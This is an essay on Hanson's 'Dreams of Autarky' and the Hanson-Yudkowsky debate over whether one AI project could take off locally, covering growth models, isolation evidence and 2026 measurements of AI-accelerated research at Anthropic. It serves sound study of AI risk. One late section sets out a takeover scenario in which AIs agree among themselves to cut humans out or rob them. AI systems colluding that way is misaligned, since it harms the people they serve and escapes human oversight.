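# Robin Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky" and the case against a self-sufficient AI project

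## Hanson's essay and the debate in which he reposted it

In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), a short essay that he revised in 2001, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people who think seriously about future technology share a common mistake. They imagine machines, colonies and communities that depend far less on the rest of the world than anything in a modern economy does. Economists call this self-sufficiency autarky, meaning that a unit makes what it needs and relies little on trade or on other people's ideas. One of Hanson's examples was a small group whose technology improves so fast that the group overtakes everyone else. In 2008 he reposted parts of the essay in a debate about whether this could happen with artificial intelligence.

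His opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued in late 2008 in a long series of posts on their blog, *Overcoming Bias*, which the institute later collected in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was the debaters' word for an AI improving itself so fast that it soon far exceeds human ability. The process behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which each gain in the AI's ability makes it better at improving itself further.

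Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed mostly about where the growth would happen. In a local takeoff, one project grows so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. In a global takeoff, the fast growth is spread over many projects and firms that trade with and copy from one another. On 18 November Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it at over 10 per cent.

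Hanson accepted that growth could be fast. He thought the next great change in the world economy might cut its doubling time to between a week and a month. He also thought the first machine minds would probably be whole-brain emulations, or ems, which are human minds copied into software. Hanson had degrees in physics and the philosophy of science before he took his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology, but in the debate he relied mainly on research on economic growth. Yudkowsky distrusted that research for this question because all its growth models describe economies run by unmodified human brains.

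### The UberTool question

Hanson had framed the dispute on 12 November with a hypothetical business plan. A venture capitalist is considering UberTool, a firm that has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. The firm will spend millions on repeatedly improving them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the important advances to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It plans to work in secret until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

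Loops in which tools improve tools are common, and Hanson granted that they drive progress, but they usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky replied that the firm, UberTool, would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains. He added that he would be suspicious if it talked about return on investment, since people who believed in such a plan would not act that way.

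Hanson's closest real example of UberTool, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, had displaced almost nobody. Three days after the first post, Hanson asked why, if the UberTool plan is not credible, anyone should believe the same story about a small team of AIs, or about one AI. An obvious weakness of this comparison is that UberTool's tools improve while the people using them stay the same, whereas a self-improving AI would improve its own ability to make improvements. But the story does isolate what Hanson found incredible and had already described in 1999, which was a closed loop of progress followed by a leap from better tools to control of everything.

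### The essay

The essay began as a message Hanson sent to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology, on 9 September 1999, and it grew over the next two years. It gives an evolutionary explanation for the supposed mistake. A cell makes most of what it needs, and a body requires only water, air, food and a little heat. Human tribes of a few tens of people divided the work among their members but needed little from outsiders. People have come to live on goods that strangers make from other strangers' parts only in the last few thousand years, and mostly in the last few centuries. Human minds evolved under the older conditions, and Hanson thinks they have not yet adapted to the new ones. His evidence is that people are surprisingly willing to restrict trade between nations, as if they did not know how much of their wealth depends on it. He proposes that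 futurists share this blind spot and perhaps unconsciously picture the political and economic unit of the future as a small tribe.

In Hanson's history, human groups were normally self-sufficient for nearly all of the past. Self-sufficient tribes did well in an unusual range of environments, but they did not become rich. On his account, modern wealth came from giving up self-sufficiency as towns, then regions, then whole countries specialised, and the gains far outweighed transport costs that look extravagant. His case against autarky is therefore that whoever cuts ties with others also loses those gains.

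He applies it to six dreams, including space colonies. Enthusiasts for these had in mind the European settlement of the Americas, but those settlers were largely self-sufficient farmers who moved to a similar environment. They went in large numbers only once the crossing cost about as much as a move within Europe. A space colony could exchange any amount of information with Earth but hardly any material. Hanson notes that self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier, and that nobody is eager to found one.

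Hanson uses "genie" nanotechnology to mean a general-purpose factory in a box that would turn a few standard chemicals into any consumer product, and even into copies of itself. When he wrote, manufacturing took about 15 per cent of GDP, including about 5 per cent for physical capital. He argues that atomic-scale control over matter would directly cut only the cost of that capital. To cut the other manufacturing costs, one machine would also have to handle quality control, waste and error recovery for every product, which would take far better AI than anyone had.

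The third dream, AI that can pass the Turing test by fooling a person in conversation, is less obviously a dream of self-sufficiency. Small software modules are cheap to copy but hard to adapt because they depend on their context, while human workers are expensive but adaptable because each has a broad stock of common sense. The dream is of a module that is both cheap to copy and adaptable, which would need far less from its surroundings than existing software did. Hanson allowed that copied human minds might achieve this, but he found the near-term prospects of other approaches discouraging.

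Two of the dreams, crypto credentials and private law, concern society. Crypto credentials would let people keep a separate digital identity for each relationship, so an employer would learn only that an applicant went to a good school. Hanson doubts that employers would accept that, and any small leak can link the identities. Private law would let any two people choose the law that applies between them, even for crime and injury. But the law that covers strangers affects how much care people take around them, so third parties would want a say in each agreement, and the law would no longer be private if everyone had a say in it.

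The remaining dream is the "local singularity", the 1999 name for a local takeoff. Hanson grants that growth could speed up again. World output had doubled roughly every fifteen years over the previous century, compared with every thousand years before the industrial revolution and every two hundred thousand before farming, so a further jump was "not crazy to imagine". But he argues that the parts of the world economy grow together. For instance, designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, but the work continues because a richer world can afford to spend more on it. When regions were isolated, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

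Every version of the local story, he argues, takes for granted a technology that is both very powerful and autonomous, and he spells this out as two assumptions:

- "Overall progress in that area must depend only on advances in this area", and a small group of researchers must be able to go on producing those advances at will.
- Great progress in that area alone must be enough to let the small group essentially take over the world.

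Hanson concluded that the world had not yet seen a technology of this kind. The word "only" makes the requirement about progress stricter than a local takeoff needs, since a project that drew nine-tenths of its progress from its own work might still get far ahead of everyone else. It is better to ask how much a project depends on others' work than whether it depends on it at all.

Hanson had at first described the usual fear as one of a small lab taking over. In the thread *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered that he would expect a sudden takeover to need at least a small country or a major corporation, unless AI had already reached semi-automated design. Hanson (1999) replied "Fair enough" and said that he had worked the point in, and the finished essay refers to "a small country or large corporation". The following summer another reader on the list, Chris Hibbert (2000), complained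 that Hanson had underplayed how much inventors depend on one another. Hanson (2000) explained that he had put less weight there because "the case isn't quite as strong", though still reasonably strong. A local takeoff in AI depends mainly on invention, so by his own estimate the argument is a little weaker for such a takeoff than for trade in goods.

### What Hanson left out in 2008

On 27 November 2008, Hanson posted excerpts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". The same day, Yudkowsky posted "Total Nano Domination", about how races become unstable once a technology makes its own parts. Hanson added almost nothing to the excerpts, except to say that their relevance should be obvious and that he would speak more directly in his next post.

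The cuts in the blog post change the argument. In the full essay Hanson concedes that "High levels of autarky are not physically impossible", and says the question is whether people will think the benefits worth the costs and so choose them. In the 1999 message he had conceded this for nanotech factories, Turing-test AI and space colonies; by 2001 he had extended the concession to all the dreams on his list, including the local singularity. The post replaces this passage with an ellipsis. It also omits the historical doubling times, his admission that much faster growth is reasonable to expect, and the section on private law, though the closing lines still mention private law without explaining it. Someone who read the argument only on the blog would see a diagnosis of futurists' psychology and a forecast, but not the economic question that connects them.

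### How far the bias argument goes

By itself, Hanson's diagnosis shows very little about the technologies, because people can hold a true belief for a bad reason. A story about ancestral tribes may explain why self-sufficient machines are easy to imagine, but it would explain this equally well if such machines really were coming. Hanson saw this difficulty, and he begins the essay by observing that sceptics explain away futurists' beliefs too (belief in cryonics as wishful thinking, for example), and that each side probably thinks it is less biased than the other. He concludes only that people should look hard for their own side's errors.

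The evidence for the bias is also weak. Hanson picked his six examples because they share a trait, so they cannot show how common the trait is. For two of them, he cites failed forecasts. Mass space colonisation had been promised within a decade or two for half a century, and AI's founders had expected success by about the time he wrote. Ordinary over-optimism would explain those failures as well as a bias towards autarky would. David Blenkinsop (1999), replying on the mailing list, offered the more mundane explanation that a complicated world is easier to think about if one ignores most of the connections in it.

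Hanson uses cells and bodies to explain where the habit of mind came from, but they are also working machines that build nearly all their own parts from a few simple inputs and copy themselves. Blenkinsop objected that organisms depend on their ecology, and Hanson (1999) answered that he had meant only "relatively autonomous", compared with how dependent people are today. A believer in local takeoff has to claim only about that much. A bacterium proves that a compact, nearly self-sufficient factory can exist, but not that engineers can build one soon or that it would outgrow a world economy full of specialists. Hanson expects the specialists to win because, he writes, small isolated units keep getting more capable, but connected ones do too and remain far ahead.

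The remaining argument is about incentives, and it has a gap. Hanson predicts that future software, factories and colonies will "typically" depend on everyone else, but a local takeoff needs only one exception. Most people who dream of a tropical island stay at home because trade makes their lives better. A project that expected to end up running the world economy would weigh those benefits differently. UberTool's plan, for example, was to forgo ordinary revenue for the sake of a larger prize. Hanson's argument therefore works only if isolation would make even a project willing to accept such losses fail.

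### Later readers

The post became chapter 26 of the debate book, which also contains a long summary of the exchange by Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk. Sotala restates the two assumptions almost in Hanson's words without naming the essay. He cites it only in an endnote, to support a different claim, that small groups find it harder to displace others as the world becomes interdependent on larger scales. His version leaves out tribes and bias. This arguably makes the argument stronger, since it no longer depends on anybody's psychology, but he concludes that a local takeoff "seems unrealistic, given today's trends", and Yudkowsky had claimed that AI would break those trends.

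After that, later writers rarely mention the essay, though they still discuss its argument. Sotala (2017), in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, examined the writer Magnus Vinding's case against a single AI taking off alone, and noted that Hanson and the nanotechnology author J Storrs Hall had made similar arguments. Vinding's bibliography of sceptics, *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* (2017, last updated in November 2023), has nearly forty entries under Hanson's name, including the debate book but not "Dreams of Autarky".

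An exception is a series on the forum LessWrong in which volunteers reread the debate post by post. Under its entry for the essay, *seq rerun dreams of autarky*, one reader raised an objection that Hanson's two assumptions do not cover. A fast AI might find it much easier to copy itself than to bring slow humans up to speed, and would then divide labour among its own copies. The reader pointed out that people do not benefit from interdependence if they are not part of it.

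## How much of a project's progress comes from outside

The first assumption Hanson examines, that a small group could supply all the progress in its own field, conflicts with his view that the parts of the world economy grow together. His doubling times show that growth has sped up twice, by factors of about 200 and nearly 70. But they cover the world economy as a whole, so they don't measure how much each part's growth depended on the others. His evidence for that dependence comes from chip design and the history of isolated regions.

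The chip example is about budgets, since a richer world pays for work that keeps getting harder. A chip maker living on its own wealth would have less to spend, but a project with patient investors might cover its own costs for some years. Isolated regions are a better test because they lacked other people's ideas.

### What isolation did to whole regions

Hanson cites nothing for his claim that small isolated regions grew more slowly, but the economist Kremer had already tested a similar claim in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He started from the fact that an invention takes the same resources to make however many people use it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone in it can use all of them. Technology should then advance faster where more people are in contact.

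The end of the last ice age provided a natural test of how much technology depends on outside contact. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island, and nearly ended contact between them. By about 1500, the larger the landmass, the more advanced its technology. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while the people of mainland Australia were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off.

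| Region | Land (million km²) | People, about 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Kremer calculates that if size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included. These are only five cases, though, and the regions differed in the quality of their land and in when the sea isolated them. Kremer's model also fits the population densities less well than their ranking. When he sets it to match the Old World's density, it predicts about 0.06 people per square kilometre for the Americas, a sixth of the estimate in the table.

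An AI project may not resemble Tasmania, where rising seas stopped ideas from moving in either direction. Kremer points out that his equation does not predict faster growth in large countries than in small ones if technology can spread between them, even after a long delay. Belgium is rich because it can use what other countries invent. A secretive laboratory is in a similar position, because its staff can keep reading other people's results while it withholds its own. Kremer's evidence therefore hardly counts against a project that uses outside work without sharing its own, though it does count against one that uses no outside work. But Belgium has not pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, and a project that relies mainly on other people's progress will tend to advance at their pace.

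### Yudkowsky's arithmetic

Yudkowsky had conceded this last point in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", posted on 26 November 2008, the day before Hanson reposted "Dreams of Autarky". Douglas Engelbart had planned to use computers to make people better at many things, including improving computers, and Yudkowsky asked why this had not led to runaway improvement. Part of his answer was that Engelbart's tools helped with only the superficial parts of thinking. Cutting and pasting text helps a writer, but most of the work of writing happens in parts of the brain that word processors don't improve, so an expected gain of 20 per cent might turn out to be 2 per cent.

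Yudkowsky also answered that Engelbart's group could improve only its own small part of computing, which advanced through the work of thousands and then millions of engineers. If a team makes 1 per cent of the progress it uses, he wrote, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work becomes an improvement of only 0.5 per cent overall. He expressed this with k, which in nuclear physics is the average number of new fissions that each fission in a reactor sets off. For a self-improving project, k measures how much further improvement each improvement brings about. The chain of improvements grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Depending on outsiders lowers k, as if only 1 per cent of the uranium in the reactor could split.

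An example with invented numbers shows how much the share matters. Suppose that a team makes a share *s* of all the progress it uses, and that every 1 per cent gain in its tools raises its own output of improvements by 1.25 per cent. Each gain then leads to another that is k = 1.25*s* times as large. If k is below 1, all the gains, including the first, add up to 1/(1 − k) times the first gain.

| Share made inside (*s*) | k | Total gain, as a multiple of the first |
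|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0125 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 0.625 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 1.125 | grows without limit |

The threshold here is 80 per cent, so a takeoff would not need the complete independence that Hanson's word "only" implies. Complete independence would not guarantee a takeoff either. If the same 1 per cent gain in tools raised output by just 0.9 per cent, k would stay below 1 even for a team that used nobody else's work.

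The share can also change. If a team makes half of the progress it uses, and then quadruples its output while everyone else keeps to the old pace, its share rises to 80 per cent. A dependent project could become nearly independent this way, but it would first have to find a fourfold gain that its rivals did not.

### An AI that does its own research

Yudkowsky expected AI to supply such a gain. Engelbart could not put the world's engineers inside his computer, but Yudkowsky wrote that if a tool were itself a mind, and could take over more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders were doing, "then it would be a different story". The next day, in "Total Nano Domination", he described an uploaded researcher living in a nanofactory as having absorbed both its supply chain and its research chain. The supply chain concerns physical inputs, which are a separate matter. The research chain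 directly affects *s*, because an AI that can do AI research turns outside progress into inside progress.

Yudkowsky gave a mathematical illustration on 5 December in "Sustained Strong Recursion". Engineers at the chip maker Intel used computers to design computers, but he guessed that giving them machines ten years older or newer would change the eighteen-month doubling time of chip performance by only about a month. He then imagined the engineers as ems running on the chips they designed. The first doubling would take eighteen months and make the engineers twice as fast, so the second would take nine calendar months, the third four and a half, and the infinite series of doublings would take three years in total.

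Chip speed in the ordinary world grows as e^t, where t is calendar time. The ems' research depends instead on the time they experience, y, which passes at the speed of the chips. This gives dy/dt = e^y, whose solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at the finite date C. Yudkowsky used the scenario to show how different the growth curve looks once researchers run on the chips they develop. He called it "not the tiniest bit realistic", since physics forbids infinite computation in finite time.

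However, he got this equation by assuming that everyone runs on the chips, including the engineers, the customers who buy the chips and the investors who pay for the factories. It describes a whole civilisation speeding up, which is nearer to Hanson's global takeoff than to his own local one. For a single firm, the equation would apply only to the progress that the firm makes itself. The illustration bears on how fast growth might become, but not on where it would happen.

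In the comments, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about what the equation showed. Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out the usual elements of even the simplest growth models. He did not list them, but such models normally include capital, labour and diminishing returns. He also noted that several factors can each help the next one grow, in a loop, without growth accelerating. Yudkowsky agreed that feedback does not guarantee an explosion. He said that a process that feeds on itself runs slower than one that does not when returns are poor enough, and that he expected most AIs not to take off.

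Kremer's paper discusses an equation by another economist, Charles Jones, in which the yearly addition to technology is g × p × A^φ. A is the level of technology, p is the population, g is each person's research productivity, and φ measures how far existing knowledge helps people find more. If φ is below 1, a fixed population makes slower and slower percentage gains, and steady growth requires a growing population. Hanson's chip example illustrates the same relationship. Kremer's own simpler model sets φ at 1 and, like Yudkowsky's, reaches infinity at a finite date. It fits world population well for most of history. A curve of this shape can fit for a very long time and then fail because of something the equation left out, as this one did when rising incomes led people to have fewer children.

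But p can also include AI researchers. A project with capable ones could raise p by running more copies of them, which could then divide the work as the LessWrong reader suggested in reply to Hanson's essay. Yudkowsky touched on this possibility in 2008 when he allowed that cheaper computing would let his ems "spawn new researchers", though he considered this the kind of effect Hanson liked to study. Carl Shulman, who also took part in the debate, developed a similar idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), where related copies of emulated minds form groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group.

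The reply's distinction between the division of labour and trade between strangers seems right. By Kremer's reasoning, Tasmania was held back by the small number of minds in contact, and a data centre might hold a great many. But in his model, each person has an independent chance of a new idea. A million copies of one AI may tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same things. If so, they would be equivalent to far fewer than a million inventors. They would also need computers to run on and machines for their experiments.

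### Can research speed itself up on the same chips?

Yudkowsky rebuilt his case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) around "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by thinking about how to improve itself. He looked for evidence in chess programs, Moore's law and especially human evolution, where brains had kept growing with no sign that the benefits were running out.

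The possibility of high returns did not much change Hanson's view. In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he accepted that machines would probably come to do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and that growth might speed up greatly. He could not see how one small project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would become better at innovation than everyone else combined, when they were all trying to innovate too. Hanson and Bostrom were partly addressing different questions. High returns would make k large for any laboratory that had the technology, and Hanson wanted to know why only one would have it.

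Later work has mostly taken up a narrower version of Yudkowsky's side of this, namely whether AI research could accelerate if the supply of chips stayed fixed. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study from the AI evaluation group METR, noted that in some economic models automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought built one such model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Its key quantity, r, is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AIs do all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Davidson and Houlden put r at about 1.2, but their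 range of 0.4 to 3.6 matters more because it includes both outcomes. Earlier estimates by researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, also fell on both sides of 1 for different kinds of software.

Much of the uncertainty is about experiments. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a thousand extra researchers may just wait in a queue for it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to try to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power. They found that researchers could replace it easily in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all when they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

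Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an intermediate formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this formula, ten times the labour on the same chips gives about three and a half times the progress. So a project could replace its entire research staff with software and still depend heavily on how much hardware it could get.

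### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about a real project is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it.

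The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

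A doubling of progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that better software is only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so software must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter equally to software, labour must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises Cotra's very uncertain estimate to about ten times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, notes that Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

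Other METR researchers have reported smaller numbers, though they measure different things. Thomas Kwa started from an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output and showed that coding could be at least 23 times faster while researchers became only 2.75 times as productive, if other work is a tight enough bottleneck. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster, with help from one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older model achieved in eight. This is direct evidence, though from a single task, that better AI speeds up work on AI. Engelbart's tools sped up work on better tools only weakly.

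Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration AI caused. A company whose researchers work faster has a good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, separate from what it uses for training. After allowing for that purchase, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This matters for Hanson's argument because the extra chips come from outside. If the pace has doubled and AI explains 80 per cent of the increase, AI's help accounts for about 40 per cent of Anthropic's present progress. On Tadepalli's view, it accounts for less than 25 per cent.

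Neither figure measures *s*. That would require knowing how fast Anthropic would advance if every other laboratory, university and supplier stopped work, which METR did not try to estimate. A doubled pace makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that k has passed 1, but does not show that it has, because a chain of improvements that is dying out also raises the pace for a time. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although according to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

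METR also compared Anthropic mainly with its own past, but a local takeoff would require Anthropic to pull away from everyone else. Some of the recent acceleration is shared across the field. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several companies now make such models.

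Anthropic has grown faster than the world economy, which expands by about 5 per cent a year at Hanson's fifteen-year doubling time. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold at OpenAI. But Anthropic depends on customers for that revenue, and spends much of it on computing power from other firms. By contrast, UberTool in Hanson's story was supposed to manage with hardly any sales.

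## Whether AI advances spread or stay with one project

A laboratory can get far ahead of its rivals only if they cannot quickly use what it learns. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", posted on 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect that they could not, even if projects kept no secrets. He was arguing against a view of the future that he attributed to Hanson, though he warned that he might have misread him. In that view, many AIs each have human-level common sense in one line of work. They trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy of AIs, owners and suppliers speeds up together.

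### Toasters and apples

Yudkowsky doubted that such specialists could exist, because skill at biological research comes from many specialised parts of the brain working together, though it may look like one ability. Building that skill alone would be like having a global economy that could manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. A chess program such as Deep Blue can beat people in its own inhuman way, but a machine that could replace a human biologist would have to form new hypotheses, handle very abstract ideas and plan far ahead. A machine with those abilities could learn many other jobs.

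Even if capable AIs will be general, as this argument holds, the advances behind them need not stay with one project. If one firm can build a machine that learns any job, several firms may be able to. The comparison also fits Hanson's view fairly well, since toasters are made by a worldwide economy of firms that depend on each other.

Yudkowsky's case for locality therefore rests more on his second argument, which is about trading cognitive content, his term for the concepts and skills an AI has learned. In 2008 a programmer could get a database of chess games, but not one program's understanding of chess in a form that another program could use. Programmers usually found it easier to let each new program learn from examples by itself. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are effectively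 in different languages, even if both run the same source code. Translation is even harder if their designs differ.

Yudkowsky thought that improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to trade. An AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with a different design. A few general algorithms might be worth selling, but the buyer would have to understand them well enough to fit them into its own design. An AI that could do that could also do AI research, and he thought the takeoff would have started by then. He allowed for exceptions, such as AIs with the same design whose makers had built them to share improvements, and superintelligences, which could probably translate improvements between designs.

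### Standards, content and twenty insights

Hanson replied three days later in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies nearly always appear in a wide variety of styles and then converge on one that later seems obvious. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail tubes, for example, were once serious contenders. As a standard takes hold, firms compete on small variations around it, and those that keep an odd design become marginal. Yudkowsky had based his view on the incompatible designs he saw at conferences on general AI, but Hanson thought commercial developers would try much harder to match standards and share sources.

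Hanson also thought that most of an AI's ability would come from its content, the many small and separable things it knows, and much less from its architecture, the few basic features of its design. He admired Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because its builders took content seriously. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content on a common design, and everyone can buy that content, the whole AI industry might grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead.

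In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, Hanson called locality "the real sticking point" and said it depended on how powerful architectural insights are and how quickly a project can find them. He imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, just enough for it to find the next. Together they would make the system 2^20, or about a million, times as effective. He thought this would be "nowhere near enough", so a local takeoff would need many more insights or much stronger ones. In AI research, he had seen only endless variations on a few old architectural ideas.

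He did not say what factor would be enough, and the answer depends on the project's starting size. If output rises in proportion to effectiveness and everyone else stands still, a project with a billionth of the world's capacity needs thirty doublings to match the rest of the world, while one with 1 per cent needs seven. Hanson's calculation therefore counts heavily against the small team of programmers the two men were discussing in 2008, and much less against a very large company.

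Yudkowsky's main evidence for powerful architecture was the human brain, which is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design. Hanson attributed the leap in human ability to culture, which let people accumulate knowledge, and considered it a one-time gain. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he would take notice of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and especially of evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important architectural way.

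### Slopes and cliffs

A week before "Wrapping Up", Hanson had argued in "Total Tech Wars" that the fear of a winner-take-all race can create one. A firm that expects its rivals to fight for total victory has reason to share nothing and to fight as well. In the comments, Yudkowsky answered that this depends on the technology, and distinguished three cases:

- **Smooth progress.** Even if nobody shares, no project can take everything.
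- **Steep progress.** If nobody shares, one project pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates. If everyone shares, the leader controls only a small part of the progress and cannot dominate.
- **Cliffs.** Sharing does not prevent a takeover. Projects may trade everything up to some date, and then one of them makes a further discovery that is enough by itself. Or a project may leave the arrangement, keep reading what the others publish and build up a private advantage.

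Expectations can decide the outcome only where progress is steep. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs. Hanson replied that anyone who thought AI was more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needed a very good argument, and that he had not yet seen one.

However, Hanson accepted in his own post that a single discovery could open a large gap. He wrote that if one group made the last breakthrough needed for brain emulation when computers were already far cheaper than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth. He disagreed mainly about how likely this was and what the winner would do next. He expected that such winners would normally spend their gains within a system of peace and property.

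### If the AIs share with one another

Yudkowsky had a fallback argument in case he was wrong about trade. If AIs shared all their advances and took off together, as in Hanson's global takeoff, they could still hardly pass those improvements on to people. Human neurons fire at most a hundred or so times a second, and brains have no means of installing an upgrade. Even ems (emulated human brains) would be hard to improve, because evolution left the brain's design tangled and undocumented. Humanity would be like a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt any of the new technology.

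The usual economic reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Yudkowsky pointed out that the principle ignores the effort of dealing with a bad partner, which includes training a worker, supervising the work and checking the results. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a person would not spend what feels like a year explaining a problem to get a slow and probably wrong answer. If the AIs had no built-in concern for people, he thought, they would find it easy and to their advantage to agree to cut people out.

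Hanson disagreed that AIs could easily exterminate or rob humans. He argued that large-scale cooperation comes from institutions such as property rights, and that AIs would need these to keep the peace among themselves. Attacking humans would threaten the rules that also protected the AIs from each other. Yudkowsky thought that human institutions work only because people also have an evolved sense of honour, and that without it the police would rob the people they stopped. Hanson answered that selfishness would make cooperation harder in small groups but not in large ones.

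His reply assumes that AIs could not write a rule that protected themselves and left people out. Human societies have often written such rules. Colonists respected one another's title to land they had taken from its inhabitants, and their courts kept working. The two men's dispute about locality therefore doesn't settle how people would fare. Even if Hanson's case against a single dominant project is correct, a takeoff shared among thousands of AI firms could still go badly for everyone else.

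### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from only its rules, without human games or hand-written features. After three days of playing against itself, it was better than any person. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side. He argued that if accumulated content were what mattered, discarding the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries should have crippled the program, but DeepMind discarded all of it and got a stronger one. One laboratory had also moved far ahead of everyone else, with a system much simpler than its predecessors.

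Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most practical software combines many such tools in large, messy systems, and he expected the same of any system with abilities as broad as the world economy's. He agreed that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

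The result was a fair test of architecture against content for Go, and Hanson's side lost. But Go is unusual, because its rules let a computer easily generate unlimited experience. Yudkowsky admitted that Go was a closed system, but answered that people had still needed centuries to learn it. The result is weaker evidence of locality. Yudkowsky mentioned that DeepMind had relied on existing ideas such as ResNets, a neural-network design published by Microsoft researchers two years earlier. DeepMind's lead came from combining public ideas with skill and Google's own chips, and other groups soon built similar programs. Yudkowsky's post discusses the debate at length but does not mention "Dreams of Autarky".

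### Services and slow takeoffs

K. Eric Drexler, whose ideas about nanotechnology Hanson had criticised in 1999, took a view of AI fairly close to Hanson's in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task. Some services would develop new ones, so AI research could accelerate without any single agent that rewrote itself. Drexler's view is open to the toaster objection, because a service that could do original research might need a general mind.

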